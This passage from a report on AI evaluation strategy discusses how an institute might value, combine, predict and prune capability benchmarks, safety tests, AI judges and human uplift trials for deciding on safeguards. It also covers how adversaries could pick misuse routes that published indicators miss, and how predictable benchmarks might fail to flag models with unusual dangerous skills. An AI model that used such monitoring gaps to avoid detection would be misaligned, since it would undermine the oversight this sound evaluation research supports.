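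Entropy is a poor guide by itself. In a larger example, the engineer could buy accurate horizontal readings, vertical readings with a shared error, and calibrations that measured that error. When choosing by value, the engineer bought only horizontal readings. Choosing by entropy led the engineer to buy calibrations but neglect the vertical readings they were meant to correct. An institute could make a similar mistake by paying to validate a benchmark that it then seldom runs. With the combined method, the engineer bought about ten horizontal readings, then calibrations, then vertical readings. A random search that ran four times as long found a set worth only 3 per cent more.

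None of these methods has a performance guarantee for decision value. Malings and Pozzi recommend trying several and comparing the results with each other and with the value of having every measurement, which no set can exceed. An analyst could also consider indicators in pairs, but she might still miss a useful group of three. For a list of 20 indicators, checking every set is simpler.

### Pairs that are worth more together

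Economists call two signals *complements* if each is worth more when the other is available. In *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010) require this to hold in every decision problem, so that V(both) ≥ V(first) + V(second) in each one. If the inequality is always reversed, the signals are *substitutes*.

They connect this definition to Blackwell's ranking of experiments by comparing two arrangements. In the first, a person has an even chance of seeing both signals or neither, and in the second, she sees one of the two, chosen at random with equal odds. The signals are complements exactly when every decision maker would prefer the first arrangement, and Blackwell's theorem gives the condition for this. The two tossed coins in Krause and Guestrin's example are complements by this test, because either coin alone is worthless to anyone who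 cares only about whether the two match.

Few pairs of AI indicators are likely to meet such a strict standard. A more realistic pair is a capability test and a record of who has access to the model. Suppose that 25 per cent of models have a dangerous capability, that malicious users can get hold of 40 per cent of models, and that the two are independent. A release is dangerous only if both are true, so the prior probability of danger is 10 per cent, as before. If both indicators are perfectly accurate, the capability test alone is worth $5 million to the regulator in the safeguards example, and the access record alone is worth $2 million. Together they are worth $8 million, so each is worth $1 million more alongside the other than alone. At a price of $2.5 million, the access record would be worth buying only if the regulator also had the capability test.

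The effect is stronger if developers keep their most capable models from the public. Out of 100 models, 42 might be capable but not widely available, 42 widely available but not capable, ten both and six neither. Learning either that a model is capable or that it is widely available raises the probability of danger only to 10 in 52, or 19 per cent, which is below the regulator's 20 per cent threshold. Each indicator alone is therefore worth nothing, but the pair is still worth $8 million.

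The original two indicators are substitutes for a regulator with ten times as much to lose. This regulator requires safeguards unless it has evidence that a release is safe, and either indicator can provide that evidence, because a model is not dangerous if it lacks the capability or attackers cannot reach it. The capability test alone is worth $15 million to this regulator, the access record alone $12 million, and the two together only $18 million. Since the same indicators are complements for the first regulator, an institute has to specify the decision before it can say whether two indicators are complements or substitutes.

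### What an AI institute would need

In AI monitoring, a sensor location would be a combination of subject, method and time, such as hacking ability measured by an agent task every quarter. Two locations would be close if a result at one helps predict the result at the other. A contamination scenario would be a particular way AI could cause harm, such as a criminal group using a model to break into hospitals.

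The water engineers could simulate each scenario because they understand how water flows through pipes. AI institutes have no comparable simulator, so experts would have to write the scenarios and judge which indicators would detect each one, how soon, and how much harm would have occurred by then. With 50 scenarios and 20 indicators, they would have to make 1,000 judgments about detection. The scenarios should deliberately include severe cases. Most of the water scenarios affected only a few junctions and a handful affected much of the city, so a small random sample would probably have missed the severe ones.

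Getting a joint distribution is harder. Krause, Singh and Guestrin suggest learning it from a pilot study or from expert knowledge. An AI institute could use past models' scores, but 20 indicators have 190 pairwise correlations, and few models have been through a whole set of benchmarks, human trials and inspections. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters about every combination of results for four questions, but 20 yes-or-no indicators have more than a million combinations. If the analyst assumes that errors are independent given whether a model is dangerous, she needs only the prior and 40 error rates. But the AI judges described earlier often made the same mistakes, so that assumption will often be wrong.

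Even with that assumption, valuing a large set can take a lot of computing. Krause and Guestrin (2009) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that calculating decision value is very hard in general, even without searching for the best set. The calculation is still manageable for 20 yes-or-no indicators, so the shortage of data will limit most institutes more than the search will.

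Errors in the joint distribution can easily change which set is best. Three runs of test A had a net value of $5.16 million, $1.06 million more than one run. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the later runs copy the first, the net value of three runs falls to $4.13 million, only $0.03 million more than one run. If the chance is 52 per cent, one run is better.

The choice of a second test is just as sensitive. The wide-net test described earlier adds $0.94 million to the value of test A if the two tests' errors are independent, but nothing if it flags every model that test A flags. An independent repeat of test A adds $0.34 million. If the two options cost the same, the institute should prefer the wide-net test only if it thinks that test's errors are at least 36 per cent likely to be independent of test A's.

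An institute that isn't sure of its joint distribution can value each set of indicators under several distributions and average the results. Krause and Guestrin point out that averaging preserves submodularity, and they suggest averaging over temperature models for different times of day. An AI institute could average over the views of several experts. It would also need to update the distribution often, because once developers start training models for a benchmark, its scores may stop predicting related abilities.

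### Protecting against the worst case

Averages are a poor guide when an opponent can choose the scenario. *Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) notes that the 2006 contest concentrated on random, accidental contamination. A poisoner who knew where the sensors were would choose a place they didn't cover. Similarly, someone who wants to misuse AI can read an institute's published list of indicators and look for a method that none of them would detect.

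To guard against this, the analyst can score a set by how well it does in its worst scenario. That score isn't submodular, so greedy selection can fail again. Suppose an institute can afford two of three indicators. A hacking test would avert 90 per cent of the harm from AI-assisted hacking and none of the harm from AI-assisted biological attacks. A biology test would do the reverse. An incident record would avert 20 per cent of either. Each test alone scores zero, so greedy selection takes the incident record first, and adding either test leaves the score at 20 per cent. The two tests together would score 90 per cent.

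Krause and his colleagues developed a way round this. The analyst picks a target, such as averting 90 per cent of the harm in every scenario, and gives no credit for exceeding it in any scenario. She then buys greedily by total credit across scenarios. In the example, the hacking test earns 90 points and the incident record 40, so she buys the hacking test. The biology test then adds 90 points and the incident record only 20, so she buys the biology test and meets the target. If she had failed to meet it within the budget, she would have tried a lower one.

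In the water study, Krause and colleagues used a related method that gives more credit for improving a badly covered scenario than a well-covered one. Detecting all 3.6 million scenarios would have taken more than 2,000 sensors, so they assumed that an attacker would choose only scenarios that affected at least 500 junctions. They could detect all of those with 23 sensors. When they placed sensors to get the best average result, the worst-case score was still zero with 50 sensors. Placing them for the worst case instead raised that score to 40 per cent with 23 sensors and 60 per cent with 50, and the average result was almost as good.

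An AI institute might have to give up more to protect against the worst scenarios, depending on how much the indicators that cover them also help with ordinary ones. It would also have to decide which scenarios are serious enough to include. If it includes a scenario that no affordable indicator can detect, every portfolio scores zero and the method can't choose between them.

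## Finding benchmarks that can be dropped

To cut a portfolio safely, an institute needs to know how its indicators overlap. It has the most data on this for automated benchmarks, because developers and testers have published thousands of scores. If the models that do well on one benchmark almost always do well on another, the institute may be able to stop running one of them. Finding such pairs is fairly easy, but a benchmark may still be worth paying for even if its scores can be predicted.

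### What score tables show

Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 (15, according to its description of the method). Rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and maths, therefore still rank models similarly.

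These figures are probably too high for an institute that monitors only new models. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that current models do differ on some highly correlated benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

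Adding older models can greatly increase the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark. Among models released in the same season, the variance of general ability is a quarter of the variance of the specific skill, so two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.2. If adding older models triples the standard deviation of general ability, the correlation rises to 0.69, although neither benchmark has changed.

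### Counting independent signals

Seventeen benchmarks have 136 pairwise correlations. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, condense such a table into one number, the *effective dimensionality*. They first find the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, then the combination on which they differ most in what remains, and so on. If λ is the variance along each of these directions, then

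effective dimensionality = (sum of the λs)² / (sum of the λ²s)

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and k if it is split equally among k directions. For example, three benchmarks, for coding, maths and persuasion, might each have a variance of 1.

| Correlations | Variance along each direction | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1, 1, 1 | 9/3 = 3 |
| Coding and maths 0.96, persuasion unrelated | 1.96, 1, 0.04 | 9/4.84 = 1.86 |
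| All 0.96 | 2.92, 0.04, 0.04 | 9/8.53 = 1.06 |

If coding and maths gave identical scores, the measure would be 1.8 even though there would be two signals, because it gives extra weight to the direction with the most variance. Sha and Zhao therefore use it to screen for overlap, not as a literal count of abilities.

In an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that gave six benchmark scores to each of 4,576 models, the six scores behaved like about 1.7 independent ones (their "effective dimensionality"). Scores on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, had a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30.

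But removing MMLU-Pro also moved the top model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places. The leaderboard averages its scores, so reasoning and knowledge had been counted almost twice. An institute that acts when a model's average passes a threshold would have to reset that threshold after dropping even a nearly redundant benchmark.

Sha and Zhao warn that effective dimensionality depends on which models are tested. Scores on a maths benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about 0.5 across all the models, but at −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones. When they sorted the models by overall score, effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. So the benchmarks overlapped less among the leading models than among the upper-middle ones, and the leading models are the ones a regulator most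 needs to watch.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, produced a more recent table with no gaps by running eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two pieces of software for running the model as an agent. One general factor again explained most of the variation. They then greedily selected 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. They conclude that the other 42 add little information. This seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in rankings unexplained, and eight models is a small sample. Some benchmarks of specialised skills, such as financial analysis and laboratory biology, were also hard to predict from the rest.

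### Predicting the missing scores

Most score tables are full of gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3 per cent of the possible entries. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest by *matrix completion*, which assumes that a few hidden numbers for each model and each benchmark explain most of the table. It works as follows:

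1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, then put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. Make a first guess for every cell from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
3. Give each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers. Multiply the model's first number by the benchmark's first, do the same with the second numbers, and add the sum of the two products to the guess.
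4. Adjust the models' numbers to fit the known scores while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat until the fit stops improving. A small penalty on large numbers keeps the method from fitting accidents in the data.
5. Calculate the missing cells and convert them back to ordinary scores.

For example, if a model's numbers are 1.0 and −0.5 and a benchmark's are 0.8 and 0.4, the correction adds (1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6 standard deviations to the first guess.

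Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because that choice predicted hidden scores best. The first roughly measures general capability, and the second separates coding and long documents from web searching and competition maths. They also report that two factors explain over 90 per cent of the variation in parts of the table that have no gaps, but this is weaker evidence because those parts are small. The part with 13 benchmarks has only six models.

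When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points, while guessing each benchmark's average would have missed by about 10. They then looked for the few benchmarks that best predict the others. Five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) gave a median error of 3.93 points, and five cheaper ones gave 4.55. Hiding scores in the same way on an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.43 points.

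The figures for the five-benchmark sets somewhat understate the prediction error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that they chose the sets using the same table on which they measured the errors. They also counted the scores on the chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. Up to 420 of the 2,604 known scores could have been counted this way. If all 420 were, only 40 per cent of the real prediction errors would fall below the published median.

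The chosen set will also go out of date. GPQA Diamond comes first in every set Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected, but Shi and colleagues list it among 13 benchmarks on which the best models already score above 90 per cent. It can do little to tell the next generation of models apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise choosing the set again whenever the table changes.

### Where the predictions fail

An institute would mostly want to predict scores for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, using only data from models released before each one. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score from the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. However, they again counted the known scores as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so with ten revealed, nearly half were automatically counted as correct, and its median error was 0.5.

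The median also doesn't show how large some of the errors are. The interval around a prediction has to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards when a model scores 60 on a hacking benchmark. If the predicted score is 40, the interval runs from roughly 26 to 54, so the regulator might reasonably skip the test. The regulator should run the test if the prediction is 50, because the interval then extends to about 64.

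Predictions are more accurate when many models have been tested on the benchmark, when its scores correlate closely with those on another benchmark, and when the table includes recent models similar to the new one. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how reliable each prediction was. The fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points.

BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. It also isn't designed for a model much stronger than all the others, for which Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend a different method. They also warn that some high correlations are based on very few models. Scores on GDPval (work tasks) and WideSearch (web research) have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had been tested on both.

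The predictions are better at ordering pairs of models than at finding the best ones. When two models' true scores differed by at least five points, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. But it typically identified only 72.4 per cent of the models in a benchmark's true top tenth, even when many of the real scores were left in the table. This matters to a regulator worried about the models that are best at hacking.

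Safety benchmarks are harder to predict. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to compare, a suite of safety tests had the lowest correlation with its closest match, at 0.62. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar general knowledge scores can have different safety scores, and that even after adjusting for capability, safety scores varied by the organisation that made the model. Knowing how capable models are is therefore not a good enough reason for an institute to drop a test of whether they refuse harmful requests.

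BenchPress predicts a model's score on a benchmark from other models' scores on that benchmark. If every institute dropped the same predictable benchmarks, no one would collect recent models' scores on them, and the predictions that justified dropping those benchmarks would get worse.

### Duplicates and general ability

Two benchmarks can be correlated because they test the same skill or because better models are better at most things. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026) separates these explanations. It compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial understanding that robots need. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, well below Epoch AI's figure, but two pairs had correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. One pair tests whether a model can locate objects in a picture, and the other tests whether it can point to a place.

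They then used nine general benchmarks to estimate each model's overall ability and removed its effect from the robotics scores. The average correlation fell to 0.25, so about half of the agreement came from general ability. The two close pairs stayed near 0.8, which suggests that the benchmarks in each pair test the same thing. The correlation between a test of planning and a test of spatial relations fell from 0.73 to 0.20. An institute could safely treat the first two pairs as duplicates, but scores on the third pair might diverge as soon as a developer trained a model for one of the two skills.

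How likely that is depends on why general ability dominates the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on every task, and a "contingent" world, in which developers work separately on many skills and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. The article finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak pattern: Anthropic's Claude models do better than expected at tasks that require acting on a computer and worse at vision and advanced maths. If developers do improve each skill separately, past correlations could break whenever a developer changes its priorities.

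Navasardyan and Davtyan also looked for a smaller suite. They scored each benchmark by multiplying how widely it spreads models (using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality) by the share of its variation that the benchmarks already chosen can't explain. Choosing the highest-scoring benchmark at each step, they found that four benchmarks kept 78.5 per cent of the total score of all 12.

This score can be high for a noisy benchmark, because random results are both widely spread and impossible to predict. A benchmark that gave each model a random result between 0 and 100 would get a score of about 0.33. The best real benchmark got 0.34 and the next one chosen got 0.14, so the procedure would normally pick the random benchmark first or second. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a benchmark may be hard to predict because it is noisy, and that checking for this requires repeated runs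 with different prompts and settings.

Repeated runs help because noise limits how strongly the scores of any two benchmarks can correlate. If a benchmark's scores correlate at only 0.5 from one run to the next, their correlation with any other benchmark's scores can't be expected to exceed 0.71, however similar the skills tested. Repeated runs don't reveal faulty questions, though. Shi and colleagues had people examine the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43 per cent in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath. An institute should check for such faults before it pays to keep a benchmark for its uniqueness.

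### Why a predictable benchmark can be worth paying for

In the safeguards example, the regulator faces 10 dangerous models in every 100. If a specialist hacking test identifies these models without error, and general benchmarks correctly predict its result for 95 models out of 100, the benchmarks could still miss 5 of the 10 dangerous models. Their 95% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the regulator can drop the test.

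If all five wrong predictions are for dangerous models that looked safe, a regulator who relies on the predictions pays for safeguards on five models and suffers five disasters, an average loss of $6 million per model. The test would cut that loss to $2 million, as before, so it adds $4 million per model, half of what it would be worth without predictions. If all five are instead for safe models that looked dangerous, the test only saves the regulator from paying for needless safeguards, and it adds $1 million per model.

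The prediction is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, so we can't judge the test's value from accuracy alone. The median error is even less useful, because it would stay the same however badly the method missed those five models. A warning is most valuable when a score departs from the usual pattern. Past scores show how often models have departed from that pattern, but not how often future models will, especially if a developer starts training for a dangerous skill that earlier developers ignored.

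Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, may be an example of such a departure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend over time. However, a model that was ahead in everything would also be ahead of this trend, and general benchmarks might then have predicted its hacking score. The method in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a more direct check because it puts a model's ability in one field on a scale comparable to its general ability. An unusually large gap between the two would be a reason to investigate.

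Zeng and Papailiopoulos state that being able to infer a benchmark's score does not make the benchmark unnecessary. Running it can still reveal where a model fails, whether the model has seen the questions before, and how it handles new kinds of data. Benchmarks also influence what developers try to improve, and predicted scores cannot replace that influence.

### Running the rest less often

An institute can save money on predictable benchmarks without abandoning them. A reasonable schedule would be:

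1. Run the tests that directly inform a safeguards decision on every new model, however predictable they have been.
2. Run a small general set on every model too, and choose it again as new scores arrive.
3. Use the small set to predict the other benchmarks, and record each prediction and its interval before running anything else.
4. Run the other benchmarks in rotation, in an order that developers can't foresee.
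5. When a score falls outside its interval, repeat the test. If the surprise persists, read the transcripts and try a different method.

The method of rotation affects how likely the institute is to miss a departure. Suppose there are 40 other benchmarks and the institute can run ten on each model. If it draws ten at random each time, a departure that lasts through four models has a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of going unnoticed. If it instead shuffles all 40 and works through them before shuffling again, every benchmark comes up once in each block of four models, and developers still can't tell when it will.

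With 90 per cent intervals, about one of the ten scores will fall outside its interval by chance, so the institute needs to budget for roughly one repeat per model. It should follow up surprisingly low scores as well as high ones, because a low score may come from a poor set-up, as with ARC-AGI-3.

Running a benchmark on fewer models saves only part of its cost. The hypothetical benchmark at the start cost £150,000 a year once built, two thirds of it for upkeep, so running it on a quarter of the models would save only £37,500. To save the rest, the institute would have to stop maintaining it, and might then be unable to restart it when a model did something unexpected. Computing costs can also be small relative to what is at stake. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 running 16 combinations of model and software three times each on all 54 benchmarks, or about $19,000 per combination.

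Shortening a benchmark may be a better way to save resources than dropping it. Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks from each benchmark reproduced its ranking of models with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.75 for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark with varied tasks, so an institute should be more careful about shortening benchmarks like it.

The evidence for this schedule is uneven. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the predictions and reliability estimates on scores they had hidden. Sha and Zhao recommend recalculating the overlap every quarter, and they found that it changes with the models tested. The exemption for decision tests follows from the arithmetic above. None of these studies tested the proposed rotation or the proposed use of prediction errors as alarms. An institute could test both cheaply by replaying past releases in order and measuring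 how soon the schedule would have detected models with unusual strengths and how many false alarms it would have raised.

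## Dividing money between human studies and cheap proxies

An institute can't afford a human trial for every model, so it has to decide how to divide its money between trials and cheaper tests. The easiest case is when both can measure the same quantity, because survey statisticians worked out the best division for that case long ago.

### One quantity measured two ways

Suppose an institute wants to know how useful a model's answers to biology questions are on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert charges $100 to rate an answer. An AI judge costs $1 per answer, but its ratings don't always match the experts'. In *two-phase sampling*, the judge rates n answers and experts also rate m of them, chosen at random. The institute starts from the experts' average and adjusts it if the judge rated those m answers higher or lower on average than the rest.

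Let σ² be the variance of the experts' ratings and r the correlation between their ratings and the judge's. The judge's ratings account for a share r² of the variation in the experts' ratings, and the institute observes that part n times. It observes the remaining share, 1 − r², only in the m answers that experts rate. The variance of the adjusted average is therefore

σ²[(1 − r²)/m + r²/n]

One more expert rating lowers this variance by about σ²(1 − r²)/m², and one more judge rating lowers it by about σ²r²/n². At the best split, an extra dollar does equal good in either place, so the institute divides each reduction by its price and sets the two equal:

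m/n = √((1 − r²)c_proxy / (r²c_human))

Reaching a given precision then costs (√(1 − r²) + r√(c_proxy/c_human))² times as much as it would with experts alone.

If the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 ratings cost $10,000 and their average has a standard error of 2 points. The table shows the cost of reaching the same precision when the judge is also used.

| Correlation | Judge ratings | Expert ratings | Cost | Share of expert-only cost |
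|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 544 | 41 | $4,644 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 295 | 94 | $9,695 | 97% |

This judge costs more than it saves when the correlation is below about 0.2. Making it cheaper would not help much, because even a free judge saves only r² of the expert-only cost, where r is the correlation. That saving is 64 per cent at a correlation of 0.8 and 9 per cent at 0.3.

### Correcting the judge

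*Prediction-powered inference*, a recent and closely related method, takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average of the expert's rating minus the judge's on the answers that both rated. Suppose the judge's average is 70, and on the shared answers the experts average 58 and the judge 68. The judge rates 10 points too high, so the estimate is 60. As long as the experts rate a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

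The basic version can still waste money, because it uses the judge's scores as they are instead of scaling them to fit the experts'. If the judge's ratings vary as much as the experts' do, the difference between the two has a variance of 2(1 − r)σ². That is more than σ² when r is below 0.5, so the institute would then do better to average the experts' ratings alone. Later versions estimate how much weight to give the judge, which avoids this problem if there are enough expert ratings to estimate the weight well.

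*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for what share of items to send to the costly rater. For a judge whose scores are already on the right scale, this rule is the same as the two-phase rule above. The paper also derives a rule for choosing which items to send. Each item's chance of being sent is proportional to the size of the error the judge is likely to make on it, and items on which the judge is very unsure are always sent. The estimate then gives extra weight to the items that had a low chance of selection.

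In their best result, a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, choosing items this way reached a target precision with about 40 per cent of the budget that the costly rater alone would have needed. But the costly rater was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they had trained the cheap one to predict its verdicts. On human-labelled answers, their methods still saved money, but choosing items by the judge's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random.

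### Do judges save money in practice?

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report larger savings in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They compared five AI systems on 4,961 prompts, using a judge that cost a sixteenth as much as the costly labels. They used a small set of costly labels to convert the judge's scores to the right scale. With costly labels on 5 per cent of the prompts, they put 99 per cent of pairs of systems in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of using costly labels on every prompt. They ordered 94 per cent of pairs correctly on average across all the label shares and sample sizes they tried. Here too the costly labels came from an AI model, GPT-5, so the study shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. An institute would need more evidence before using a cheap model to replace people.

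The saving was so large partly because one set of labels served all five systems. Judging all five costs 5 units per prompt, and labelling 5 per cent of one system's answers adds 0.8, for a total of 5.8 units, compared with 80 for labelling every system's answers. At that 5 per cent share, uncertainty about the conversion made up about 90 per cent of the variance, so labelling more answers would have improved precision. For a single system, the two-phase rule gives a best share of about 17 per cent, which would reduce the variance by about a quarter for the same money. An institute that only wants to rank systems needs fewer labels than one that needs to know whether a score is above a threshold.

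Two papers from October 2026 are less encouraging. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. They used human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, then used those rates to estimate the other model's accuracy from the share of its answers the judge accepted. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 per cent of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking directly.

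An accurate judge can still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right, and a judge accepts 95 per cent of its correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The judge is right 86 per cent of the time, but according to the paper's formula, using it would more than double the number of human labels needed.

This seems to be more of a problem with the method than with the judge. The method uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, although each label is also direct evidence of the model's accuracy. Two-phase sampling uses the labels for both purposes. In the same example, the correlation is 0.52, so two-phase sampling with a nearly free judge would need about 27 per cent fewer labels than direct checking. Choi and colleagues' method makes more sense when the labels come from an earlier model and so give no direct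 evidence about the new one, but in that case the judge's error rates may also have changed.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used real human judgments to compare the elaborate methods with a very simple one. The simple method sorts the answers into ten groups by the automatic judge's score, has people label the same proportion of each group, and averages the labels, weighting each group by its size. After this grouping, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. A method that chose items adaptively beat its own random control for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but beat the ten-group method for only four.

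They also found that giving some groups more labels than others can backfire, particularly when the judge is confident about answers on which people disagree. Reducing the error in each system's score did not always make it easier to pick the best system. An institute starting from nothing should probably use the ten groups and add refinements only if a trial on its own data shows they help.

### What the human trials found

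These methods work because an institute can collect hundreds of answers that both people and a judge have rated. A human uplift study costs far more and produces one result for the models it covers. The main published trials from 2025 and 2026 still fit in a short table.

| Trial | People | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site laboratory trial | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work, with or without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
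| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours each | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| METR's first productivity trial | 16 experienced programmers | 246 of their own tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR's follow-up | 57 programmers | More than 800 tasks, same approach | Tasks took 18% less time for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |

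*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from three companies, without the usual safety filters. The trial was by far the largest of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight and ten participants.

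Cheap evidence had suggested a much bigger effect. METR (2026), in a post on the trial's lessons, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters also expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The superforecasters' medians (8 and 16 per cent) were the closest, and the virologists' (30 and 40 per cent) were the furthest off.

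The trial doesn't prove that AI was useless, however. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose a regulator had thought AI equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. Learning only that the difference was not significant should have lowered the probability of doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent. The details are more informative. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

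The second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect using models of about the same generation. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The AI models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Since the models were similar, the gap between this result and Active Site's probably has more to do with what each trial measured. Questions about laboratory work are easier to delegate to an AI than the work itself, and participants in both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

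METR's first productivity trial also contradicted the predictions of the programmers and outside experts, who had expected AI to save time. In the follow-up, METR (2026) tested ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones and found signs of a speed-up, but the intervals for both groups include a slowdown. METR concluded that AI probably did speed up the work by late 2025, but that the trial could not establish by how much because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Dubach reports that 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers withheld some tasks for this reason. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

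Recruiting more programmers of the same kind would not solve this, because they would withhold the same kind of task. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, trials that need people to work without it will get harder to run, and the missing tasks may well be the ones AI helps with most.

Researchers have also run trials of AI in political persuasion and education, and Hong and colleagues say that such trials often contradict benchmark results. Persuasion is easier to study in people than laboratory work because participants can talk to a chatbot from home and report their opinions right afterwards. There is therefore less reason to rely on a proxy.

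### Why more proxy data can't remove a bias

The judge in the earlier example rates biology answers 10 points too high. With 100 ratings, its average has a standard error of 2 points and a typical total error of √(10² + 2²), or 10.2. With a million ratings, the error is still 10. The average of four expert ratings has a standard error of 10 points, so $400 of expert ratings is as accurate as $1 million of judge ratings. Extra ratings from an uncorrected judge also make a wrong estimate look more certain. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95 per cent intervals from raw judge scores, none of the 50 intervals contained the true value.

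Medical researchers have long faced this problem. They often use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because waiting to see who dies takes years. A surrogate can be closely correlated with the outcome and still mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

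In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value for a patient, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help the doctor predict the outcome. In a trial of AI help, the treatment is access to AI, the surrogate might be a score on a written test, and the outcome is success in the laboratory. The condition requires that people with the same score do equally well in the laboratory whether or not they had AI.

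A correlation between virology test scores and practical skill, measured among people working alone, is unlikely to hold for novices using AI. An expert who scores well has usually spent years at a bench, while a novice may get the same score by copying from a chatbot. The novice's score therefore indicates less practical skill, so relying on the correlation would exaggerate what AI lets novices do. The two biology trials fit this explanation, though they used different people and tasks.

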